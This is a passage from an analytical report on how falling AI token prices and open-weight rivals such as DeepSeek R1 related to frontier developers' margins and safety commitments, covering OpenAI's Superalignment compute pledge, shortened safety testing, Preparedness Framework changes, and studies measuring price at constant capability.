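These prices do not show how much the developers kept after serving costs. BQ Prime's *GPT-4 Turbo, Custom GPTs, Assistants API And More* quotes OpenAI as saying that it could afford the GPT-4 Turbo cut because it had "optimized its performance". The evidence for lower serving costs is stronger for GPT-4o mini. Small models need less computation for each token, and *Mini but Mighty* reports that OpenAI described GPT-4o mini as roughly the size of the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters.

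DeepSeek-V2, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in May 2024, shows in more detail how serving costs can fall. A model uses everything earlier in the conversation to generate each new token. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. In long conversations, these lists can fill a chip's memory, which limits how many customers the chip can serve at once.

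Developers had already tried to shrink the store of keys and values by having parts of the model share them, but the results did not match those of the standard design, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). DeepSeek-V2 used a new method, multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's keys and values into one short list of numbers. The model stores only that list and uses it to rebuild what it needs when generating the next token.

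The saving can be large. A hypothetical model might have 60 layers, each with 64 attention heads (units that process the preceding text in different ways), and each head might store a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token. The standard method would then store 2 × 60 × 64 × 128 numbers per token, or 983,040. If each layer instead stored one compressed list of 512 numbers, the total would be 30,720, which is 32 times fewer. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 50,000 tokens would need about 98 gigabytes with the standard method and 3 gigabytes with compression. The same chips could handle many more conversations at once, but not 32 times as many, because rebuilding the keys and values takes computation and the model's weights also need memory.

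DeepSeek also divided large parts of its models into "experts". For each token, a small network picks a few experts to use. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains that the compressed store saves memory while the experts let a large model process text quickly. If a model has 100 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion for each token, it does roughly a tenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size, though the host still needs enough memory for all 100 billion. DeepSeek kept both techniques in its later models, including R1, which drew much more attention in 2025.

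DeepSeek published its method, so closed developers could also use it to lower their costs and protect their margins.

### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made its best-known promise of resources for safety in July 2023, four months after the 90 per cent price cut. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would have four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who headed the company's work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the work.

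OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. That could mean a fifth of this computing power each year, or a fifth in total, which would be 5 per cent a year if spread evenly. Either way, the amount was based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the company's computing power would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. The promise also covered work on the whole problem, to which OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute, although it called the new team its main research bet.

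Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team did not get close to 20 per cent under any of these readings. The company's quarterly budgets gave it much less, and OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent, and that the promise could even have meant 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

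Tech Brew later summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. On the loosest reading of the pledge, OpenAI could still have made up the difference later, but it disbanded the team within a year.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI told the remaining members of their team, who had numbered about 25, that it was reassigning them within the company. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of broader research efforts. By August, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person across most tasks) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

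### Whether price pressure explains the team's end

Leike blamed the company's priorities, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five of Kahn's sources agreed, and said the team's access to computing power got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about its budget.

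One source disagreed about the timing, saying the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the conflict could have made the shortage worse but cannot fully explain it. All of Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI, or both. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

None of the explanations in Kahn's account involves falling prices, thin margins or free models. The dates do not show whether price competition played a part, because OpenAI cut the price of its best model in the same month as the boardroom conflict. But it had made the pledge soon after an even larger cut to the price of its cheap model, when it had good reason to expect further cuts. It also had money from Microsoft, so it did not have to fund research from its margins alone.

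Price cuts could still have contributed by making chips scarcer. Cheaper tokens attract more use, and chips used to serve customers are not available for research, so a safety team can lose computing power while revenue grows. But none of the people Kahn quotes made this connection, and a company with high prices and popular products could face the same shortage. Leike's complaint about products fits a race to release new models better than a shortage of money.

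OpenAI kept up some of its safety work as its prices fell. The company said that GPT-4o mini, its cheapest model, had the same safeguards as GPT-4o, which more than 70 outside experts had tested. GPT-4o mini was also the first model in OpenAI's API trained with the instruction hierarchy, which helps a model resist attempts to override its instructions. These are OpenAI's own claims, and the outside experts tested the larger model. Such protections are useful to businesses that build on the model, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to provide them even at 15 cents per million tokens. By contrast, the Superalignment team was working on systems that did not yet exist, and no customer was paying for the results. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical work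 about future ones.

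## 2025: DeepSeek R1 and how frontier developers responded

DeepSeek released two large open-weight models within a month. V3, a general-purpose model released in late December 2024, used the memory-saving methods of DeepSeek-V2. R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It was V3 trained further to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 had done since September 2024.

DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on par with o1. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that o1 scored higher on 6 of the 11 benchmarks where DeepSeek reported results for both models. Its analyst thought o1 was probably still a little better overall, because developers tend to publish the results that suit them.

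The difference in price was much larger. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, according to VentureBeat, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. A job with 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens cost $105 on o1 and $3.84 on R1.

DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify, host and sell the model. The company also allowed customers to train their own models on R1's answers, a practice called distillation, and released six smaller models it had made this way. In the price formula, R1 reduced L, the extra value buyers got from a closed reasoning model.

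However, R1 was not the only cheap reasoning model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek Debates* that Google had released Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking a month earlier, at a lower price. It beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google published. OpenAI would therefore have faced pressure on its prices in 2025 even if DeepSeek had kept R1 closed.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

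DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

Outside checks support the reported chip-hours for V3. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's chips needed to run at only about 23 per cent of their theoretical speed to do this in the reported time, which is not unusually efficient. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.5 million chip-hours using its own formula, close to the reported figure. Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost roughly another $1 million.

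But the $5.6 million covers only the chip time for training the model, not salaries, data, failed experiments or the research behind the design. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to servers worth about $1.6 billion, which it shared with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and financed it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar gap for another open model. Training that model would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, but this figure covers applying the developers' best recipe, without any major new research ideas.

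How much the omitted costs matter depends on what a rival wants to do. A host that sells access to R1 pays none of them. A company that wants to train a similar model can use DeepSeek's published methods and skip some of the research. A company that wants to build the next frontier model has to pay for its own experiments, and V3 is not evidence that it could build that model for $6 million.

### The market reaction

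On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* (Baptista) attributed the wider fall in AI shares partly to DeepSeek's low training cost. Investors doubted that American companies needed to spend billions of dollars on advanced chips if DeepSeek had managed with so few.

This was mainly a judgement about demand for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded, so the stock market did not directly show what investors now expected them to earn. Patel and colleagues also thought the judgement was wrong, because cheaper models were attracting more use and chip rental prices were rising.

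OpenAI's private funding is better evidence of how much money it had to spare. Investors valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024. By April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* was calling it a "$300bn company", based on its valuation in a new funding round. Investors evidently did not expect competition from DeepSeek to wipe out OpenAI's future earnings. Whatever R1 did to OpenAI's margins, the company could still raise money for safety work in the months that followed.

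### Low costs or a subsidy?

R1's low prices could last if the model was cheap to run, but they might rise if DeepSeek was selling it at a loss and High-Flyer stopped covering the losses. In January, analysts suspected DeepSeek was earning little or nothing. Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's large margins and DeepSeek's very small ones, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers.

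On 1 March, DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving V3 and R1, and claimed a theoretical profit of 545 per cent of its costs. It calculated this as if every token had been billed at R1's prices. The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* gives the figures needed to repeat the calculation.

| Item | Quantity in one day | Rate | Amount |
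|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion tokens | $0.14 per million | $48,000 |
| Other input | 266 billion tokens | $0.55 per million | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion tokens | $2.19 per million | $368,000 |
| Theoretical revenue | | | $562,000 |
| Serving cost | 226.75 servers, with 8 chips each, for 24 hours | $2 per chip-hour | $87,000 |

Revenue exceeds serving cost by $475,000, or about 5.45 times the cost. The gross margin is 85 per cent of revenue.

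DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower than its theoretical revenue because it charged less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night, and let people use its website and app for free. Still, it needed to collect only 15.5 per cent of the theoretical revenue to cover its serving cost.

The calculation assumes the $2 rental price and leaves out training and salaries. It also counts only the servers in use. At night, when fewer customers were active, DeepSeek moved chips to research and training. A host with no research of its own would have to pay for those chips while they sat idle, so its cost per token would be higher.

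In May, an outside team came close to reproducing DeepSeek's results. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test of V3 on 96 Nvidia H100 chips. The team used separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers, because reading mostly needs computing speed and writing mostly needs memory. It also spread the model's experts over many chips and copied the busiest ones, so that fewer chips had to wait for others.

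Each server of eight chips produced about 22,300 output tokens per second, or 80 million an hour. The team estimated the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for V3. R1 has the same architecture as V3, so its tokens should cost about the same to generate, but DeepSeek charged twice as much for them. The test used steady traffic and short prompts of 2,000 tokens, so a commercial service would probably do worse.

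R1's API price therefore seems to have been well above its serving cost, and the free app was the subsidised part. The analysts' suspicion fits V3 better, because in January DeepSeek was selling V3's output at a promotional price of about $0.30 per million tokens, only slightly above the cost LMSYS later measured.

R1's price was low mostly because the model cost little to serve, so closed developers could not expect the competition to end if DeepSeek's backer stopped subsidizing the model. But Patel and colleagues expected Western developers to copy DeepSeek's published methods almost immediately.

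### "Less of a lead"

On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Altman called R1 impressive for its price, promised much better models and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later, he wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that OpenAI would keep producing better models but would have "less of a lead than we did in previous years" (Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*).

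These statements are the most direct evidence that R1 affected a frontier developer's plans. They are about speed and technical lead, as in Armstrong and Bostrom's racing models, and include no promise to cut prices. It is harder to tell which releases OpenAI brought forward. It launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on the day of the Reddit session, but had already announced in December that the model would arrive around the end of January.

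Altman also reconsidered OpenAI's policy on open weights. He said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but added that some colleagues disagreed and that the matter was not OpenAI's highest priority (Willison, 2025).

### Prices in 2025

The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens, with the cost of the same job as before.

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Cost of the job |
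|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | $15 | $60 | $105 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $3.84 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 | $375 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | $10 | $40 | $70 |
| OpenAI o3 | June 2025 | $2 | $8 | $14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | $13.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | $15 | $75 | $120 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 | $40 |

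A month after R1, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 at nearly a hundred times R1's price for the same job. The Decoder considered its improvement over earlier models modest and its price out of line with a market where models were becoming interchangeable. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July.

In June, OpenAI cut the price of o3, its standard reasoning model, by 80 per cent. It said the model was unchanged and that it had found a cheaper way to serve it. It gave no cost figures, so the effect on its margin is unclear. On the same day it launched o3-pro for customers who wanted the best answers. This version uses more computation for each answer, and OpenAI priced it at ten times the new o3 rates.

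GPT-5 cost the same per token as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did for prompts of ordinary length, which suggests that OpenAI set its price with Google in mind. R1 was still much cheaper than both, so even if it influenced GPT-5's price, OpenAI did not have to match R1's price.

Anthropic waited longer to cut prices. It had charged $15 and $75 for its Opus models since March 2024, and kept those rates for ten months after R1. It then priced Opus 4.5 at a third of the old rates, and presented the cut as a way to bring its best model to more customers. By then OpenAI and Google were selling strong models for much less. R1 is unlikely to have been the direct cause, given the delay, though cheap models in general may have played a part. Researchers have since tried to separate these influences statistically.

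### OpenAI releases open weights

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Fortune (2025) had reported in April, citing industry insiders, that DeepSeek was only part of the reason for OpenAI's change of policy. Business customers also wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI found it harder to justify keeping everything closed as its rivals caught up.

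The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters and uses 5 billion of them for each token, compared with 37 billion for V3, so it needs much less computation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts its training at 2.1 million H100 chip-hours, or $4.2 million at the rate DeepSeek used. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5 as a closed model. It could therefore compete with free models at the cheaper end of the market without giving away its highest-earning product.

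The release also shows that competition did not always shorten testing. In July, Altman postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests, saying that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it remained below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI accepted the delay even though several Chinese developers were already giving away capable models. But gpt-oss was free, so the delay cost OpenAI no direct sales.

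### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM, but now sometimes had less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that testing had also become less thorough, with fewer resources.

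The reports link OpenAI's cut in safety testing time to pressure to move quickly. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) set the cut in the context of a race to build powerful AI, and City AM named Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to stay ahead of. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) named open-weight competitors such as DeepSeek, but it is a brief second-hand account with no evidence of its own for the connection.

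OpenAI had just raised more money than ever, which makes a shortage of money a less likely explanation for the reduction in resources. It is also unclear how much of the change came after R1, because the comparison with GPT-4 covers two years.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's policy for managing the most severe risks, which it had updated four days after the Financial Times story. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that better reasoning methods let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI therefore planned to rely on automated tests for every covered model, with slower expert studies when its internal safety group asked for them.

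This reply is partly reasonable, because an automated test that takes a day can be as informative as one that used to take a month. But it does not address the testers' complaint that the work had become less thorough, and human experts need time to find some dangers. The framework also normally requires no extra safety measures for a smaller or compressed version of a model that OpenAI has already judged to be below its "High" threshold. This exemption speeds up the release of cheap models, and is sensible if compression adds no dangerous abilities.

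### The clause about less careful rivals

The updated framework sets two thresholds of danger, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" capability in biology, for example, if it could help someone with only basic training create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

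A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust these safeguards if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

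An open-weight release could trigger the clause. Suppose a developer publishes a model with High capability in biology, and users can easily remove its refusals. Even weak safeguards at OpenAI would then be more protective than the rival's, so that condition would not restrain OpenAI much. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but it also becomes easier to meet as the number of freely available dangerous models grows, because each additional model adds less risk.

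OpenAI could also take rivals into account without using the clause. Under the framework, its safety group is supposed to consider the existing risk from other companies' models when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Only the clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge an adjustment publicly. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, although OpenAI (2025) said in February that a committee of its board could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

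R1 did not meet the conditions. OpenAI believed that even its own most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and R1 was no more capable than o1. The clause does not mention prices or OpenAI's lead. OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents the clause as a response to changes in the risks that other developers create. OpenAI may also have worried about losing customers to less restricted models, but the text is not evidence of that.

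Another change drew more attention at the time. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. According to the framework, persuasion did not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI planned to deal with political manipulation through its usage rules instead. The explanation did not mention price or competition.

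### Late safety documents at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and xAI had signed commitments to be open about how they manage severe risks. Google said that the March version was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documents when the model became generally available.

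Google released the model before its model card, which suggests that it put speed ahead of documentation. Thin margins are a poor explanation for the delay, since Google could pay for a model card out of its advertising income and was one of the companies driving prices down. The late card does not prove that the testing was late or poor, but outsiders had no way to check while people were already using the model.

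xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It missed the deadline in May and published the document in August. In July it had released Grok 4, which it described as the most intelligent model in the world, without a model card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the results did not appear until a model card came out in August.

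xAI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, more than OpenAI was asking for o3, so it was not competing mainly on price. As a newcomer trying to overtake OpenAI and Google, it had a reason to hurry. But its public statements do not establish why the documents were late, and a small safety staff or a low regard for paperwork would explain the delay equally well.

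## How researchers measured the fall in prices and the response of buyers

List prices are a poor measure of how much cheaper AI became, because the models kept changing. GPT-4o cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 for the same job, but it was also a better model. A buyer who needed only GPT-4's ability could soon get it for even less. Researchers therefore fix a level of ability and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it.

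### The price of one exam question

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured the fall in prices for five benchmarks in their September 2026 report, *The Plunging Price of Thought*. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* describes their work. The calculation starts with a test and a score. One of the tests is GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that a score of 75 per cent on Epoch's scale means 75 per cent of the way from pure guessing to a perfect result. Guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, so a model must get 25 + 0.75 × 75 = 81.25 per cent right to reach that score.

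Epoch then calculates each model's average cost per question by multiplying the number of tokens it uses by its price per token. The price at constant quality on each date is the cost per question of the cheapest model that reaches the score.

OpenAI's o3 reached the 75 per cent level at an average of 30 cents per question. GPT-5.6 Luna, a later OpenAI model, reached it at 0.04 cents, 725 times less. OpenAI cut o3's price by 80 per cent in June 2025. If the 30 cents reflects the launch price, that cut lowered the cost of the same answers to 6 cents without a new model, and newer models account for the remaining factor of about 145.

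The speed of the fall depends on when it began. Pplware dates o3's release to 31 January 2025, less than 18 months before Luna's result. But Epoch AI lists the smaller o3-mini under that date and o3 itself under 16 April. A 725-fold fall averages 67 per cent a quarter over 18 months, and about 73 per cent a quarter over the 15 months or so from April.

The price in that example fell faster than the general trend. Epoch estimated that, across all five benchmarks and many score levels, the price of a given level of performance fell about 47 per cent a quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8 per cent of the original, which is the 13-fold annual fall that newspapers reported.

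Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given level of ability. The average fall was 66 per cent a quarter then and 32 per cent a quarter two years later. If sustained for a year, the first rate would cut the price 75-fold and the second less than fivefold. Emberson and Roodman suggested that the first seller to reach a level can charge a premium until rivals catch up, but they did not test this. If they are right, L in the price formula would be shrinking towards zero for that level of ability. The same pattern could appear if engineers find the easy savings first, in which case the developer's margin need not fall.

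### How far to trust the estimates

Developers can train a model specifically to do well on a popular test, a practice known as "benchmaxxing", so that it reaches a given score cheaply without being equally good at other work. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, prices fell faster on tests without randomized elements, which are easier to prepare for. This suggests that benchmaxxing explains some of the decline. Prices also fell at different rates by subject, by 39 to 43 per cent a quarter for games and 50 to 52 per cent for mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, prices barely moved between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of the year. The average fall of 47 per cent a quarter is therefore a poor forecast for any particular task.

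*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a somewhat lower estimate. It found that the price of fixed performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year, or 33 to 44 per cent a quarter. The study combined old price pages from the Internet Archive with benchmark results collected by Epoch, so it is only a partly independent check on Epoch's figure. Both figures are far below the upper end of an earlier Epoch estimate, which put the fall at a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. That earlier estimate used the price per million tokens, so it did not account for newer models using more tokens per question.

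These figures are for a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model the day it appears. Few companies do that, so most save less than the figures imply.

### Price per token, price per task and the bill for the best model

In a hypothetical example, a leading model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, so an answer costs 2 cents. A year later, its successor charges $5 per million but uses 6,000 tokens, so an answer costs 3 cents. A small new model matches the old one's accuracy at $1 per million and 3,000 tokens, or 0.3 cents an answer. The leading model's price per token has halved, but a buyer who insists on the best model pays 50 per cent more per answer, while a buyer satisfied with last year's quality pays 85 per cent less.

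*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, reports a similar pattern. The cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply, but the cost of a fully correct answer to any one question rose, because answers grew longer faster than tokens became cheaper. Across the questions that both older and recent models had answered correctly, the median cost of a correct answer still fell from 5.2 to 3.9 cents, since cheaper models could now answer them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best score, cost the same per token as Gemini 4 Argon but used about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer.

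The last few points on the test were the most expensive. A score of about 88 per cent cost less than $3 for all 150 answers, about 95 per cent cost $8, and another 3.5 points cost $20 more. A frontier developer can still earn a large margin from customers who need those last points, but nearly two thirds of the questions had become easy enough for models to answer reliably for about a cent each.

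*The Price of Progress* found the same divergence on a larger scale. While the price of a given level of performance fell, the cost of running the newest frontier models on benchmarks grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. A developer can therefore lower its price per token every year and still collect more from each task, as long as customers keep moving to the newest model.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to measure the price per task with a different method, a hedonic regression. This method uses all the models in the sample, not just the cheapest, to estimate how price usually varies with measured quality. It then estimates how much the price of a model of unchanged quality moved from month to month. For completed tasks, the central estimate was a rise from April 2025, but the margin of error ran from prices roughly halving each year to more than doubling, so the data cannot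 show whether prices rose or fell.

The study's weak point was its token counts. It measured each model's token use only once and applied that number to earlier months, so two thirds of its observations rest on a later measurement. Its per-task prices also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had been the cheapest at some level of performance. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Epoch's.

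Indexes of customer spending are even harder to interpret. The data company Silicon Data tracks what users pay for tokens. Its index nearly doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, then fell almost 20 per cent by early July. The Los Angeles Times article *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) warned that the fall did not necessarily mean AI had become cheaper, because the index reflects both prices and customers' choice of models. If a customer moves half its tokens from a $10 model to a $1 model, the average price it pays falls to $5.50 even though neither seller has changed its price. Losing those tokens may hurt the seller of the expensive model more than a small price cut would.

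### Why buyers kept paying for closed models

Demirer and colleagues used their OpenRouter and Azure records to find out what buyers actually paid, since prices at constant quality show only what they could have paid. Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with the same measured intelligence. Yet open models' share of tokens stayed below 30 per cent throughout the period, according to a passage quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*.

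Many buyers spent the savings on better models. A summary of the research by Demirer and colleagues reports that the average price, weighted by use, stayed fairly flat while the price per unit of intelligence fell. The blogger asator, in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes the later journal version, in which the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. The researchers compare this to the history of personal computers, where customers kept paying similar amounts for much better machines. A frontier developer loses little when its old models become cheap, as long as customers move up to the new ones.

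Loyalty to a single developer was weaker. The leading models and their makers changed often, and no model sold best for every kind of use. More firms used several models over time, but Demirer and colleagues found that most still concentrated their use on one. They interpreted this as firms trying out alternatives rather than relying on several models at once. A developer can therefore have all of a customer's business for a while, then lose most of it when the customer settles on another developer's model.

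Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology studied the same puzzle in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, combining OpenRouter's records with data on each model's performance. According to MIT Sloan, they found that closed models handled nearly 80 per cent of tokens, even though open models cost 87 per cent less to use. Open models also reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance on release and soon made up much of the difference.

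The two groups describe this gap differently. Nagle (2025) wrote in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* of value "left on the table" when organizations overlook open models. Demirer and colleagues thought closed models probably differ from open ones in ways that intelligence scores do not capture. If buyers simply do not know about cheap alternatives or have put off switching, closed developers could quickly lose their price premium once customers look into them. The premium could last if closed models are more dependable on long tasks or include the support and security guarantees companies need.

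Some of the reasons fall between the two. Tom's Hardware points out that a company changing models has to check the new one's benchmark claims, trust an unfamiliar supplier with its data and risk another price change. The work and risks are real for the buyer, but they don't make the closed model any better. They also shrink if a marketplace such as OpenRouter makes switching easy.

By 2026 open models had a much larger share of use on OpenRouter, with 69.1 per cent of tokens in a snapshot that Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Shares of tokens exaggerate how much revenue closed developers lost, however, because open models are cheaper. If open models cost 87 per cent less, closed developers would collect about 97 per cent of the money with 80 per cent of tokens, and about 77 per cent with 30.9 per cent of tokens. These estimates are rough, because the price gap may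 have changed and OpenRouter attracts customers who like to compare prices. Many large buyers purchase directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and do not appear in its records.

### When a price cut raises revenue

When the price of tokens falls, revenue can rise or fall depending on how much more customers buy. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity sold for each 1 per cent cut in price. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers revenue if it is below 1.

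Alder, the hypothetical company from the first section, sold 100 trillion tokens at $10 per million. Serving them cost $4 per million, so it earned $600 million. The table shows what happens if Alder halves its price, assuming elasticity is the same at every price.

| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Revenue | Gross profit if serving cost stays at $4 | Gross profit if serving cost falls to $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
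| 0.5 | 141 trillion | $707 million | $141 million | $424 million |
| 1.1 | 214 trillion | $1,072 million | $214 million | $643 million |
| 2 | 400 trillion | $2,000 million | $400 million | $1,200 million |

Demirer and colleagues estimated short-run elasticities just above one, close to the value in the middle row. In that row, Alder's revenue rises by 7 per cent, but its gross profit falls by nearly two thirds unless the cost of serving each token also falls.

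The authors call the estimate preliminary, and the response may be larger over a longer period because a firm may need a year after prices halve to build a product that takes advantage of them. A single developer may also face a higher elasticity than the market as a whole because it can win customers from rivals, though it loses that gain if they match its price cut. However, *State of AI*, the 2026 study of OpenRouter, found only a weak response to price.

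Growth in total spending doesn't establish that elasticity is above one. The Los Angeles Times reported in July 2026 that token prices had fallen more than 90 per cent since 2023 and that total spending had roughly doubled in a year. But models also became far more useful in that time, and many companies began buying them. Spending could have grown for those reasons even if elasticity was below one, in which case developers would have earned more by keeping their prices up.

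### How far open models trail

A closed developer's advantage over free open models also depends on how soon those models catch up. To measure the lag, researchers take a new open model's score and find when a closed model first scored at least as high. The lag at that score is the time between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag at three months. For the period since January 2026, it estimated an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

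An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still score much lower, because closed models advance in jumps. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) made a similar calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. A customer who needed the best model available would have considered GLM-5.2 more than a few months behind.

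Critics argue that public benchmarks make open models look better than they are. The essay *how far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see and train for. Both showed a similar trend, but the public tests understated how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. If the same ratio applied to Epoch's average lag, it would be nearly eight months. The essay also notes that private tests can overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host that runs an open model badly will make it perform worse.

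The lag varies by task too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* claims that many recent improvements in closed models do not show up on public benchmarks. It also claims that distillation has become harder, because agents learn less from another model's answers than from elaborate practice tasks, which developers can keep private.

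Epoch's figure of four months happens to match the profitable life assumed in the earlier hypothetical example, where one month of extra testing used up a quarter of it. The average closed model probably stays profitable for longer, because buyers kept paying for closed models well after open ones had reached similar scores. But another closed developer may cut into that income sooner than open models do, since it can win over customers who would never consider an open model.

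### The cost side

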